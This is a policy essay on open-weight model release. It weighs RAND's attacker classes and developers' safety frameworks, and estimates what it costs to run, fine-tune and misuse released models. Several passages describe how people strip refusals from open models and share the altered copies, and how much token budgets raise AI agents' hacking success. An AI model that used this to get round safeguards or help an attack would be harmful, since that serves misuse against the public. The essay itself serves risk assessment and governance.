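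The new level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state outside attackers. These may include dedicated insider-risk teams, background checks, round-the-clock incident response, and exercises in which testers imitate advanced persistent threat groups (skilled hackers, often working for a state, who stay inside a network for a long time).

RAND puts insiders and crime syndicates in OC3. Google DeepMind therefore now recommends extra defences against roughly the attackers its CBRN reasoning gave it grounds to discount, yet it has kept that reasoning. The company may no longer rely on the premise that such groups would keep a stolen model to themselves, or that reasoning may now serve only to explain why it stops short of SL3. The change log gives the purpose as protection against non-state actors and insider threats, which fits either reading. *Google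 DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the stronger standard but criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

Version 3.1 also adds a lower "tracked" threshold for CBRN risk. It covers the same low to medium resourced actors, but for attacks that could cause significant rather than severe harm. Google DeepMind recommends no particular security level for models that reach it. This threshold could matter more for open models than the higher one, because a model would normally reach it first and the company must now assess the remaining risk before deploying such a model externally. The assessment still has no separate standard for open weights, which the company cannot take back once released.

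### Security up to the day of publication

The European Commission's drafters used RAND's levels for a similar purpose. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* examines the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. For models that pose "systemic risk", the draft refers developers to RAND's SL3 and includes separate measures against weight theft and insider threats. SL3 corresponds to OC3, so the implied attackers are crime syndicates and disgruntled employees. *Safety Security Framework*, an outline of a developer's safety policy, also sets SL3's security goals as the minimum.

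Neither reference helps after a release. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* objects that the draft code's commitments to secure unreleased weights do not address the risks of public ones. Users of a published model can also disable a watermark that might have helped investigators trace its output. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open-source models from most obligations unless they pose systemic risk. A developer who followed the draft could therefore have protected a model with systemic risk against OC3 attackers for months, then made it available to those attackers by publishing the weights.

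Securing a model's weights before an open release can make sense. A developer that hasn't finished testing the model may still decide to withhold it, and a theft would take away that choice. But the OC class the developer guards against has no bearing on whether it should eventually publish the weights.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* also addresses theft, but its proposal starts closer to the question of release. It proposes that any model a company uses internally that poses more risk than the best model it has deployed publicly should have security broadly able to defeat attackers at OC4 or above. The gap between the two models is a rough guide to what a thief would gain, as *v* is, although the comparison leaves out other companies' open models.

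### The missing probability

Stelling and colleagues pointed out that RAND's levels use the word "likely" without giving a probability, a weakness that all these policies inherit. In their wider assessment, they scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, Cohere came last with 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

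Stelling and colleagues want a developer to begin by setting a risk tolerance, expressed as a probability and a severity of harm. The developer should then pair each sign of danger with a measurable standard of protection, and show that meeting the standard keeps the risk within the tolerance. The rule "If a model crosses the CBRN threshold, apply SL2" makes such a pairing, but nobody can check whether it keeps the risk within a stated tolerance without knowing how often SL2 would fail.

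Because "likely" is vague, two companies could truthfully claim to meet the same security level while having very different protection. Suppose one takes the word to mean that its security defeats 70 per cent of operations in a class, and the other takes it to mean 95 per cent. If ten independent operations target each company, the chance of at least one theft is 97 per cent at the first and 40 per cent at the second.

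The missing figure matters less to a decision about release when attackers would probably fail anyway than when they would probably succeed. Against a single attempt, the two companies' values of *a* are 0.30 and 0.05, so the expected loss through theft is six times higher at the first. The gain from release is 0.70 × *v* for the first and 0.95 × *v* for the second, a difference of about a third, so a rough value of *a* is good enough to estimate what publication would give attackers. When theft would probably succeed, as it might for a top state, the estimate needs a more precise value, because a chance of theft of 0.70 leaves a gain six times as large as a chance of 0.95 does.

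Stelling and colleagues graded what companies have written rather than what they do, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They also calculate that a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, so the median developer could improve a good deal by using practices that already exist.

### Twelve developers' attackers

RAND's classes describe the attacker more specifically than most safety policies do when they cover misuse rather than theft. Zhang surveyed the twelve developers that had published such policies by 21 April 2026 and extracted every description of the people they expected to misuse a model for CBRN weapons or cyberattacks. Eight of the policies show how much these descriptions vary.

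| Developer | CBRN misuse | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | A moderately skilled person, for example with an undergraduate's understanding of offensive cyber operations |
| Anthropic | People with basic technical backgrounds; for novel weapons, teams with expert backing and moderate or greater resources | No description |
| G42 | A person with only introductory biology | "Even a determined actor" |
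| Google DeepMind | Low to medium resourced actors, unlikely to steal at the level of OC3 | Well-resourced state actors |
| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A malicious expert; a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill, up to well-resourced groups of high skill | No attacker as such, but work that would take expert teams a month or more |
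| Microsoft | People with a general science education, up to experts with doctorates | Low-skilled people, up to well-resourced experts |
| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts | People acting alone; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker in either field. Zhang used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Version 3.1 had come out four days before the survey's cut-off, but the attackers in it are the same. Of the descriptions in the survey, only Google DeepMind's cites an OC class, to explain who would not steal the model.

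Magic gives the most exact description, specifying an undergraduate's skill, time and budget of $1 million. The model becomes a concern when such a person has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. The budget also covers computing power to use the model, whereas the budgets in RAND's table are for stealing one. Magic's figures are therefore more relevant to open release than RAND's, though Magic did not write them for that purpose. They match none of the OC classes, because the student has OC3's budget and roughly its time but works alone.

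The other policies leave testers to guess what kind of attacker they mean. Zhang asks what makes someone an expert, what "well-resourced" means, and where low skill ends and medium skill begins. These questions matter because several of the same companies promise realistic tests. Microsoft wants testers to take account of the resources attackers would have, and OpenAI aims for the high end of what attackers would get out of a model. Nobody can tell whether a test meets such a standard unless the company has specified the attacker. The companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that developers state their assumptions about the tools, skills and resources an attack requires, and about attackers from novices to advanced persistent threat groups.

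Most of the developers that describe attackers make closed models. Zhang finds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have largely published no descriptions, and suggests that they may also lack a strategy. That suggestion goes further than the evidence, because a company can think about attackers without publishing its conclusions. But without published descriptions, outsiders have nothing to check before an irreversible release. A developer that offers only closed access can be vague about attackers at first and learn about them by monitoring its users.

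The divide is only partial. OpenAI has released open weights, Meta plans to publish those of Muse Spark 1.2, and Z.AI helped write the actor tiers described in the previous section. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* distinguishes states from other actors and high skill from low, and for weapons it sets its thresholds by how much a model would help someone carry out a particular threat scenario. This is the right kind of threshold for a release because it concerns what attackers gain, not whether they could have broken in. Zhang's remedy for vague descriptions is to rate an attacker on six separate attributes.

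### Risk models with OC attackers

SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* goes further than any of these policies in using the classes to describe misuse. For each of nine scenarios, it estimates how much economic damage a type of cyberattack does in a year and how AI changes that figure. Some scenario names include an OC class, such as "OC3 Ransomware" and "OC4 Infrastructure - Disruption".

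The team splits the damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts in a year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the harm when it does. In its simplest form the calculation is a multiplication:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 100 gangs each attempt four attacks a year, one attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs the victim $500,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by a fifth, the damage rises to about $41 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how modest increases in all four factors can together double the damage.

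The real models use ranges instead of single numbers. The team first used threat intelligence, past cases and expert review to estimate each factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. It used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, to divide the attack into steps, and estimated the chance of success at each step. It then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system with a given score on Cybench and BountyBench, two tests of hacking ability. A simulation drew repeatedly from the resulting ranges to produce a spread of possible damages. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the general method.

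Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect for one scenario, in two rounds with a discussion in between. To produce more estimates, the team used language models as simulated experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values. The models' estimates were close to the human experts' for probabilities but often much lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. The models also predicted less total risk, and the gap widened as the test tasks got harder.

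In seven of the nine scenarios, AI at the level of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The damage rose significantly further when the team assumed an AI system that could reliably complete every task in both tests. All four factors contributed, and none dominated. Among the steps of an attack, AI helped most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and doing the final damage, although its effect on each varied widely.

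AI did not consistently help weaker attackers more than stronger ones, or the reverse, which is the most useful result for the question of open release. An OC class roughly describes what an attacker can do without AI, but on this evidence it doesn't predict how much AI will add. A developer therefore has to work through the particular crimes rather than assume that an open model will mainly help either amateurs or attackers who are already capable.

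The evidence is tentative. The team recommends against using its exact numbers for decisions, and human experts disagreed widely about quantities. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a later discussion of the method, identifies the reliance on just two benchmarks as probably the main limitation. Experts sometimes doubted that a given test task was relevant to the step they were estimating. The team is working to add other evidence, such as trials on simulated networks.

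The models also don't measure what a release adds, because their baseline is attackers who make little or no use of AI. To estimate *v*, the team would have to use today's closed services and open models as the baseline, then change each factor to reflect one more open model. The models' structure would suit that task well because it includes the number of attackers, which a release could raise along with each attacker's capability.

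*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, comes closer to addressing the effect of a release, though it does not use the OC classes. It considers "moderately skilled actors" who want to build a worm like WannaCry or NotPetya, which spread from computer to computer and damaged data around the world in 2017. Their main obstacle is developing an "elite exploit", which works against widely used software, gives extensive remote control of a machine and spreads without anyone clicking on anything. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled actors to develop one, the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year.

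In a pilot survey, the researchers also asked cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters what would happen if the capability became widely available, as it could after an open release of a sufficiently skilled model. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that some worm would do at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and the median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the respondents disagreed about which policies on release and safeguards would reduce the risk most. The estimates also assume wide availability, but publishing a model that could write such exploits would give the capability to a quarter of moderately skilled actors only if that many could afford to run the model and knew how to use it.

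## What it costs to use weights that are free to download

Someone who wants to do harm with a released model has to get the weights, run the model, perhaps alter it, and then carry out the harmful act. RAND's budgets, from $1,000 for OC1 to $1 billion for OC5, cover only the first step, and only when the weights are guarded. Once a developer publishes the weights, that step is free. The other steps still cost money, but the amounts have little to do with RAND's figures, and the OC definitions leave out much of what the attacker has to buy.

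### Getting the weights

Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, an index of open models, recorded about 410,000 downloads of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 within a month of its release on 4 September 2026, none of which required breaking into a system. The number of people who downloaded it is unclear, because one user or automated system can download a model many times.

Almost every part of an OC definition is irrelevant when the weights are free to download. A downloader needs no information security skills, attack infrastructure, inside access or colleagues, and the download takes hours rather than months. A public release normally includes the model's architecture too, so the downloader has to pay only for computing power.

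### Running the model

The simplest way to run an open model is to pay a company that hosts it. Zhang cites a price of $3 per million output tokens for Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in April 2026. At that price, OC2's budget of $10,000 buys about 3.3 billion tokens. At roughly three words per four tokens, that is 2.5 billion words, which would take a person 19 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A lone attacker who only asks the model questions will never come near spending OC2's budget. Using that many tokens requires an agent, a model that works through a long task by itself with software tools.

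Newer models give very different results. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026), which benchmarks AI models, ranked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 highest among models with public weights. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher, but Moonshot had not yet released the weights. By 3 December it was the leading open model, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI* gives prices for V4.1 Flash, the earlier Kimi K3, and DeepSeek-R1 at its release.

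| Model | Price per million output tokens | Output tokens for $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | $2.19 | 4.6 billion |
| Kimi K2.5 (April 2026) | $3.00 | 3.3 billion |
| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | 0.7 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | $1.20 | 8.3 billion |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.60 | 16.7 billion |

The table includes only the tokens a model writes. Whoever runs an agent also pays for the tokens it reads, and it reads many because it keeps rereading its own earlier work. Input tokens are cheaper, at $0.15 per million for V4.1 Flash off-peak. If an agent reads nine tokens for every one it writes, $10,000 covers about 51 billion tokens in total.

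MiniMax, another Chinese developer, says $10,000 would keep four copies of its open model M2.5 running for a year, according to The Decoder's *MiniMax M2.5 promises "intelligence too cheap to meter"*. That is exactly OC2's budget, but an OC2 operation lasts only several weeks. If MiniMax is right, the same money would run about fifty copies for a month, though this doesn't show how good their work would be. RAND's definition still gives OC2 a headcount of one, which is accurate but no longer indicates how much work the operation can do.

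### Running it in private

An attacker who doesn't want a hosting company watching him has to run the model himself, which costs far more at the start.

Zhang puts the price of an Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, at roughly $40,000. Each has 80 gigabytes of memory. V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters (individual weights), so at one byte each they fill almost seven H100s, and an eighth processor leaves some working space. The attacker would pay roughly $320,000 for those eight, plus the price of the rest of the machine. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 35 H100s, or $1.4 million. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve both costs, usually with some loss of quality.

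Renting is much cheaper for a short project. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, eight processors cost $24 an hour, so $10,000 pays for about 17 days of continuous use. Rates vary a good deal, but at this one a lone professional with OC2's budget and several weeks to spare could run one of the best open models in private for much of that time. An amateur with $1,000 would get less than two days.

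Smaller models cost even less to use. Alibaba designed Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model with 80 billion parameters, partly for programmers to run on their own machines. In compressed form, it fits on a single H100. By Alibaba's own account, it matches Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on coding tasks.

Of the OC attributes, only budget and time are very relevant to these costs, and budget no longer separates attackers as RAND intended. Someone who spends $320,000 on processors has the budget of an OC3 syndicate but may be one wealthy person with no ability to hack into a system. RAND's infrastructure column covers equipment for cyberattacks but not the processors this person needs.

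### Altering the model

An attacker may want to fine-tune the model, either to weaken its refusals or to make it better at a harmful task. Zhang puts the cost of buying a processor cluster for fine-tuning at $50,000 to $1 million, and the cost of large-scale malicious fine-tuning, like OpenAI's pre-release test on gpt-oss-120b, at $1 million to $10 million. The higher range applies to a serious attempt to find out how dangerous a model can become. Weakening refusals is generally a smaller job, and many people can use one altered copy without paying for the fine-tuning.

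Using the weights also takes skill, but in machine learning rather than information security. An experienced intruder who has never trained a model would rank high on RAND's scale but might still have to hire someone or find a copy that someone else has altered. Insider access no longer helps, although a former employee of the developer may know something useful about how the company trained the model.

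### Carrying out the act

The last cost depends on the kind of harm. Zhang collects figures on what past attackers spent, in 2026 dollars. A study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 found that nearly all cost less than $50,000. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent roughly $69 million on its programme to make sarin, a nerve agent. Zhang estimates that the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware group, cost between $1 million and $10 million.

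These sums overlap with RAND's budgets but cover different things. Someone planning a chemical or biological attack spends the money on premises, equipment and materials, and also needs knowledge of the field, which he can't simply buy. If a weapons programme costs millions, saving a few thousand dollars on tokens makes little difference, and the model matters only if it prevents expensive mistakes or replaces an expert the group could not recruit.

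For a cyberattack, most of the OC definition matters again. The attacker needs intrusion skill, infrastructure that investigators can't easily trace to him, and perhaps an inside accomplice. But his target is now a hospital or a bank, which may be much easier to break into than an AI company. He may also hand much of the work to the model, in which case running it becomes a large part of the cost of the crime.

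### What a larger token budget buys

In March 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, published evidence on what extra spending achieves. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes how each tested frontier models released before and during November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, far more than testers usually allow. Both used software that let a model keep track of its earlier work over long runs.

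Success rates kept rising as token budgets grew, and newer models gained more than older ones. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points, so spending more money still helps, but with diminishing returns. OC3's budget is a hundred times OC2's, or fewer than seven doublings.

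At the 50-million-token limit, these attempts cost AISI around $10 each on average and always less than $60. At the average price, OC1's $1,000 would pay for 100 attempts and OC2's $10,000 for 1,000. All five of RAND's classes could afford the longest attempt AISI made, so over this range an attacker's budget limits only the number of attempts.

Irregular proposes dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. If an attempt costs $10 and one in five succeeds, each success costs $50. In both sets of tests, the cost per success fell at first as the budget per attempt grew, then rose, because an agent that has made a fatal mistake can keep using tokens after it can no longer succeed. The measure suits laboratory tests better than real attacks, because a tester can repeat a task as often as needed, while a failed attack may alert the victim.

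AISI acknowledges that its samples were too small to measure success rates precisely and that it couldn't fully separate the models' ability from the help of the surrounding software. It had tested only cyber tasks, so it followed up with *More compute, more capability*, which also covers software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and healthcare. In cyber and software work, the tokens an agent needed grew roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An hour-long task took millions of tokens, and a week-long task took billions. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

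Differences in budget start to matter on those week-long tasks. OC2's 3.3 billion tokens of Kimi K2.5 might cover one or a few such tasks, while OC3 could pay for a hundred times as many.

Extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, as it can by running a program, and less when feedback is slow or absent. By that reasoning, a large token budget should help a hacker more than it helps someone trying to grow a pathogen, though AISI did not test this. Experiments to grow a pathogen take days and can fail for reasons no model can detect.

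Other evidence on cyber tasks is mixed. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that a much larger token budget barely improved one model's performance on Cybench, although the model ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failures. Its experiments used limits of 2.5 million and 5 million tokens, well below the range in which AISI saw its late successes. AISI also says that many earlier models soon stopped benefiting from extra budget, so the two results may differ because the models differed in ability.

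*Beyond Success Rate* (2026) took finished runs and worked out what each would have achieved with less money. On Cybench, more spending raised success, though unevenly, typically by allowing longer exploration and more chances to recover. On a test of defensive work, extra spending brought no meaningful improvement. If this pattern held generally, cheap tokens would help attackers more than defenders. Two benchmarks are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, but the question matters to defenders who expect open models to help both sides equally.

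### Who can afford the largest models

Tse and colleagues accept that low running costs make open models easier to misuse, but expect the risk from the largest ones to remain limited to well-resourced actors. The hardware prices above partly support this. Few amateurs can spend $320,000 on processors, let alone $1.4 million, and fewer still would know how to keep 35 processors working together.

But people can use a large model without owning the machine it runs on. Vercel runs a gateway through which developers reach many AI models. In August 2026, open-weight models processed 56 per cent of the gateway's tokens and accounted for 14 per cent of the spending, according to Vercel figures reported in TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*. A token from an open model therefore cost, on average, about an eighth as much as a token from a closed one.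 Vercel's customers are software developers, but a criminal with a payment card would pay the same prices.

Tse and colleagues are right about people who want to run the very largest models in private or retrain them, but their argument doesn't extend to everyone who wants to use one. Using a hosted model takes little money and hardly any expertise, though the hosting company can refuse a request or report a customer. Only the developer or its chosen partners can host a closed model, whereas anyone with enough processors can host an open one, so an attacker can look for a host that doesn't scrutinize its customers.

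The cost of running a model with a given level of ability also falls over time. An attacker who can't afford to run this year's largest model may be able to afford a smaller one next year that does the same work. Because a release is permanent, a developer that relies on a model's size to keep weak actors from using it should say how long it expects that protection to last.

### Dollar boundaries go out of date

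The amount of computing a fixed budget buys changes over time. The output tokens that cost $10,000 from DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 would cost about $2,700 from V4.1 Flash off-peak. An amateur with $1,000 can now buy more than a third of the tokens that OC2's whole $10,000 budget bought then, and from a better model.

The average price per token on Vercel's gateway dropped by 23.2 per cent in August 2026, the third monthly fall in a row, although part of that may reflect customers switching to cheaper models. According to PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, DeepSeek and MiniMax have since cut prices again, and MiniMax claims a 70 per cent reduction in cost, which would make a budget go more than three times as far.

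The best open models have instead become more expensive. Kimi K3 costs five times as much per output token as Kimi K2.5 did, and the tokens that $10,000 bought from DeepSeek-R1 would cost about $68,000 from K3. In September 2026 the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the closed leader, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). That 40 per cent discount is much smaller than Vercel's averages suggest. A dollar boundary can therefore be too high for one open model and too low for another on the same day.

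RAND could defend keeping its 2024 budgets in July 2026 because its scale describes break-ins, and the costs of a break-in include salaries and bribes as well as computing. A developer that uses the figures to describe misuse has less justification, since it can look up what its own model costs to run. It would do better to state a budget in tokens or processor-hours and convert that into dollars on the day of release. Even a token budget goes out of date, because newer models often solve a task with fewer tokens, but AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 per cent of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks.

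### The price of a break-in

AI agents are also changing what attackers can achieve with RAND's budgets in the kinds of operation those budgets were meant to cover. AISI measures the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes four times out of five. For frontier models, that length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. At that rate, frontier models can complete tasks almost six times as long after a year with the same number of tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then significantly exceeded the trend, though AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting change. With 50 million tokens per task, the trend over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper.

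RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some attacks might change substantially. Researchers who helped create the RAND scale write in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP) that AI models will increasingly empower less-resourced adversaries. OC2's lone professional can now buy hundreds of attempts by an AI agent. Experts gave OC2 a score of 2 out of 5 for finding unknown software flaws, but they did so before such agents existed. Security teams that rely on the 2024 scores probably underestimate the weaker classes.

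RAND also objects that judging a state's attacks by their total cost makes its next operation look much harder than it is. Analysts often estimate that total to decide whether an attacker could carry out an attack. RAND gives the example of an estimate that a way to take over a computer through the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has such a tool does not pay for it again. If it uses the tool in 50 operations, the average cost is $10,000 each, which is OC2's entire budget, and the fifty-first operation may add far less.

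The developer of an open-weight model has already paid for its training, so anyone who downloads the weights pays only for what they do with the model.

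## How one group's work on a released model serves others

A skilled team can fine-tune a released model once and publish the altered copy, which everyone else can then download as easily as the original. An attacker's own budget is therefore a poor guide to what he can use, because someone else may already have paid for the fine-tuning.

### One alteration, many users

If a team spends $50,000 altering a model and 1,000 people use the result, the work costs $50 per user, or 50 cents if 100,000 people use it. If the team gives the altered model away, it bears that whole cost, and each user pays only to run the model.

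The alteration in this example costs five times OC2's budget, so RAND's scale would put the team in OC3. An amateur with $1,000 could not have funded the work, but he can use the result. He could also use the result of a $5 million alteration, which an OC3 team could not fund either.

A team might give its work away, on principle or to build a reputation, or it might charge for it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li et al., 2025) describes a web service built on such a model that reportedly has over 14,000 active users, many of whom pay $19.99 a month. A thousand subscribers at that price would cover $50,000 in under three months.

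It also takes only one team to do this. If 100 teams are able to make a particular alteration and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of making and publishing it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95 per cent. A developer may therefore be right that the typical skilled team would probably not bother, even though the alteration is likely to be published.

Shared alterations also change *v*, which measures what the weights add to an actor's abilities. In the earlier worked example, *v* was 1 for an amateur and 6 for a crime syndicate. Suppose that 3 of the 5 units between them come from the syndicate's ability to alter the model and the other 2 from its experience of crime. Once somebody publishes an equally good altered copy, the amateur's *v* rises to 4 and his gain from release rises from 0.99 to 3.96, while the syndicate's gain stays at 5.40. The 3-to-2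 split is invented, but any advantage that comes only from being able to alter the model will disappear in this way.

### Four types of actor

The actor types in the framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI fit this situation better than RAND's classes do. Tse and colleagues distinguish at least four types by what each can do with a model's weights. The last column below compares these types with the OC classes, a comparison Tse and colleagues do not make.

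| Actor type | What they can do with a released model | Comparison with the OC classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Run it with existing software and use bypasses that others have published, without changing the weights | Could belong to any class, including a syndicate of experienced hackers who know nothing about machine learning |
| Skilled developers | Fine-tune or edit it on a single machine with public tools | Often one person, as in OC1 and OC2, but with a different skill |
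| Professional teams | Fine-tune it fully, build agents around it and optimise the whole system | Perhaps the size of an OC3 group, but may be unable to break into anything |
| Well-resourced actors | Work on it with expertise, private data, money and computing power comparable to a developer's | Probably richer than an OC4 operation, since training a leading model can cost far more than $10 million |

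Unlike RAND, Tse and colleagues give no figures for headcount, time or money, so the boundary between a skilled developer and a professional team is unclear.

Their more important claim is that the interaction between the tiers matters more than any one tier. A professional team or a well-resourced actor can remove a model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users can then run without making any difficult changes themselves. Someone who assessed each tier separately could correctly conclude that ordinary users can't alter the model and that professional teams are few, and still miss most of the people who end up with an altered copy.

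RAND's scale doesn't account for one group's work helping another. Each OC class includes the capacities of the classes below it, but a weaker class gains nothing from a stronger one. This is a simplification even for break-ins, because hackers share tools, and RAND expects new insights and infrastructure to make existing attacks more accessible. A defender can respond to a shared hacking tool by fixing the flaw it exploits. The developer of an open model can publish a corrected version, but can't make anyone adopt it, and people who want the altered copy will keep it.

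### Leaks that ended in publication

Stolen or leaked weights can spread in the same way. In both of RAND's examples of irreversible leaks, from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024, the files ended up on public websites.

Meta had made its LLaMA model available to approved researchers and government organisations, according to Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (2023). Somebody then posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easy to get through various torrents, and that someone had asked on Meta's own code page for a torrent link to be added. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but defended how it releases models.

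VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access for leaking a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. The files appeared on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and an anonymous user linked to them on 4chan the same day. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the model equalled or beat Mistral's best openly released model in most early tests by users. A watermark may help a company find out who leaked a file, but it doesn't stop anyone from running it. Mistral had also saved money by building the leaked model on Llama 2, whose weights Meta had paid to train.

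Neither leak seems to have required much hacking. RAND's list of attack vectors includes access that the organisation itself approved, which is apparently all Mistral's leaker needed. His attacker class made no difference to who could use the model afterwards.

The formula for the gain from release left this out, because it counted only the chance that a class would steal the weights for itself. Let *ℓ* be the chance that somebody else leaks them to the public. If the two events are independent, the gain becomes:

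gainᵢ = (1 − *a*ᵢ) × (1 − *ℓ*) × *v*ᵢ

With *ℓ* at 0.2, the amateur's chance of getting a closed model's weights rises from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent. At the original *v* of 1, his gain from release falls from 0.99 to 0.79. Leaks therefore weaken the case for keeping a model closed in proportion to their likelihood, which a developer can reduce by giving fewer people copies. Capacity predicts *ℓ* poorly. A state that steals a model has good reason to keep it to itself, while an enthusiast at a customer's office may want everyone to have it.

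### How many altered copies there are

Several researchers have counted the models on Hugging Face that lack safeguards. Lin and colleagues started from a small set of known examples and traced how other models and training data were derived from them. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched names, tags and descriptions for words people use to advertise such models. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* gives a more recent figure for models altered by one method.

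| Source | Date | Models | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | 15,461 per model on average |
| Sokhansanj | 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | 43.1 million in total, with no figure for 837 of the models |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000 of one type, against about 600 in 2024 | Not given |

The average that Lin and colleagues report implies about 179 million downloads, four times Sokhansanj's total. Much of the difference arises because their list includes original models whose developers never gave them safeguards, including one from Mistral with 20 million downloads. The ten most downloaded models account for nearly half of the total, and fewer than 8 per cent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. Sokhansanj's total is the better measure of downloads of altered copies, although a keyword search will miss any that their makers described discreetly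 and may include some that still refuse certain requests.

The 43.1 million downloads he counted are roughly as many as one popular open model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had received by then. The models he found made up less than half a per cent of the over 2 million that Hugging Face hosted at the time. People share most derivative models for other purposes. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21 per cent of the site's downloads to models fine-tuned from an existing one, and another 16 per cent to models put through more general training.

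The tenfold increase NPR reported probably overstates the growth in altered models as a whole. The method was new, and researchers at NCITE, a US counterterrorism research consortium, found that models made with it now outnumber those altered in other ways. A year earlier, Lin and colleagues had counted 548 models made with this method and 1,620 that people had trained or fine-tuned, so some of the increase must come from people changing methods. Sokhansanj also noticed that fewer new altered models were appearing each month by the summer of 2025.

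Sokhansanj's figures give some support to the claim about interaction between tiers. The 8,608 models came from 1,303 accounts, but 20 of those accounts were responsible for 85.8 per cent of the downloads, and five for 60.6 per cent, so a few people do work that a great many others use. But they don't look like the professional teams and well-resourced actors that Tse and colleagues had in mind. Sokhansanj judges from the account names that most are individuals or small groups, which would make them skilled developers at most.

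About three-quarters of the models that Lin and colleagues found were compressed versions of models that already lacked safeguards. One person removes the safeguards, another shrinks the result to fit an ordinary computer, and a third runs it. There are therefore far fewer separate alterations than models, but the compression lets people with cheaper machines use each alteration.

As with GLM-5.3, download totals do not show how many people use a model. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of how people use open models, warns that the totals overstate use particularly for small models. Most altered copies are small. The totals can also understate use, since a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers. A download does not indicate a crime either. Of the models that Lin and colleagues examined, 3,446 were advertised for sexual or other adult role-play and only 413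 for offensive cybersecurity. None of their ten categories is for weapons, although another 5,056 models were advertised for general use without restrictions, which could cover anything.

### Limits on what users gain

Compressing a model may make it less accurate, and careless fine-tuning can spoil abilities that the user wanted to keep. This is a weak protection, though, because removing safeguards did little harm to performance on general tasks in earlier experiments that Sokhansanj cites.

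Hosting sites can take altered copies down. Because a few accounts are behind most of the downloads, a site could remove most of the current supply in a day by acting against 20 of them. Lin and colleagues report that Hugging Face has so far mostly waited for complaints. It had marked 16.5 per cent of the models they studied as unsuitable for some audiences. They also found a third of the models on five other platforms. Removal makes altered copies harder to find, which may deter casual users, but people who already have a copy can upload it again.

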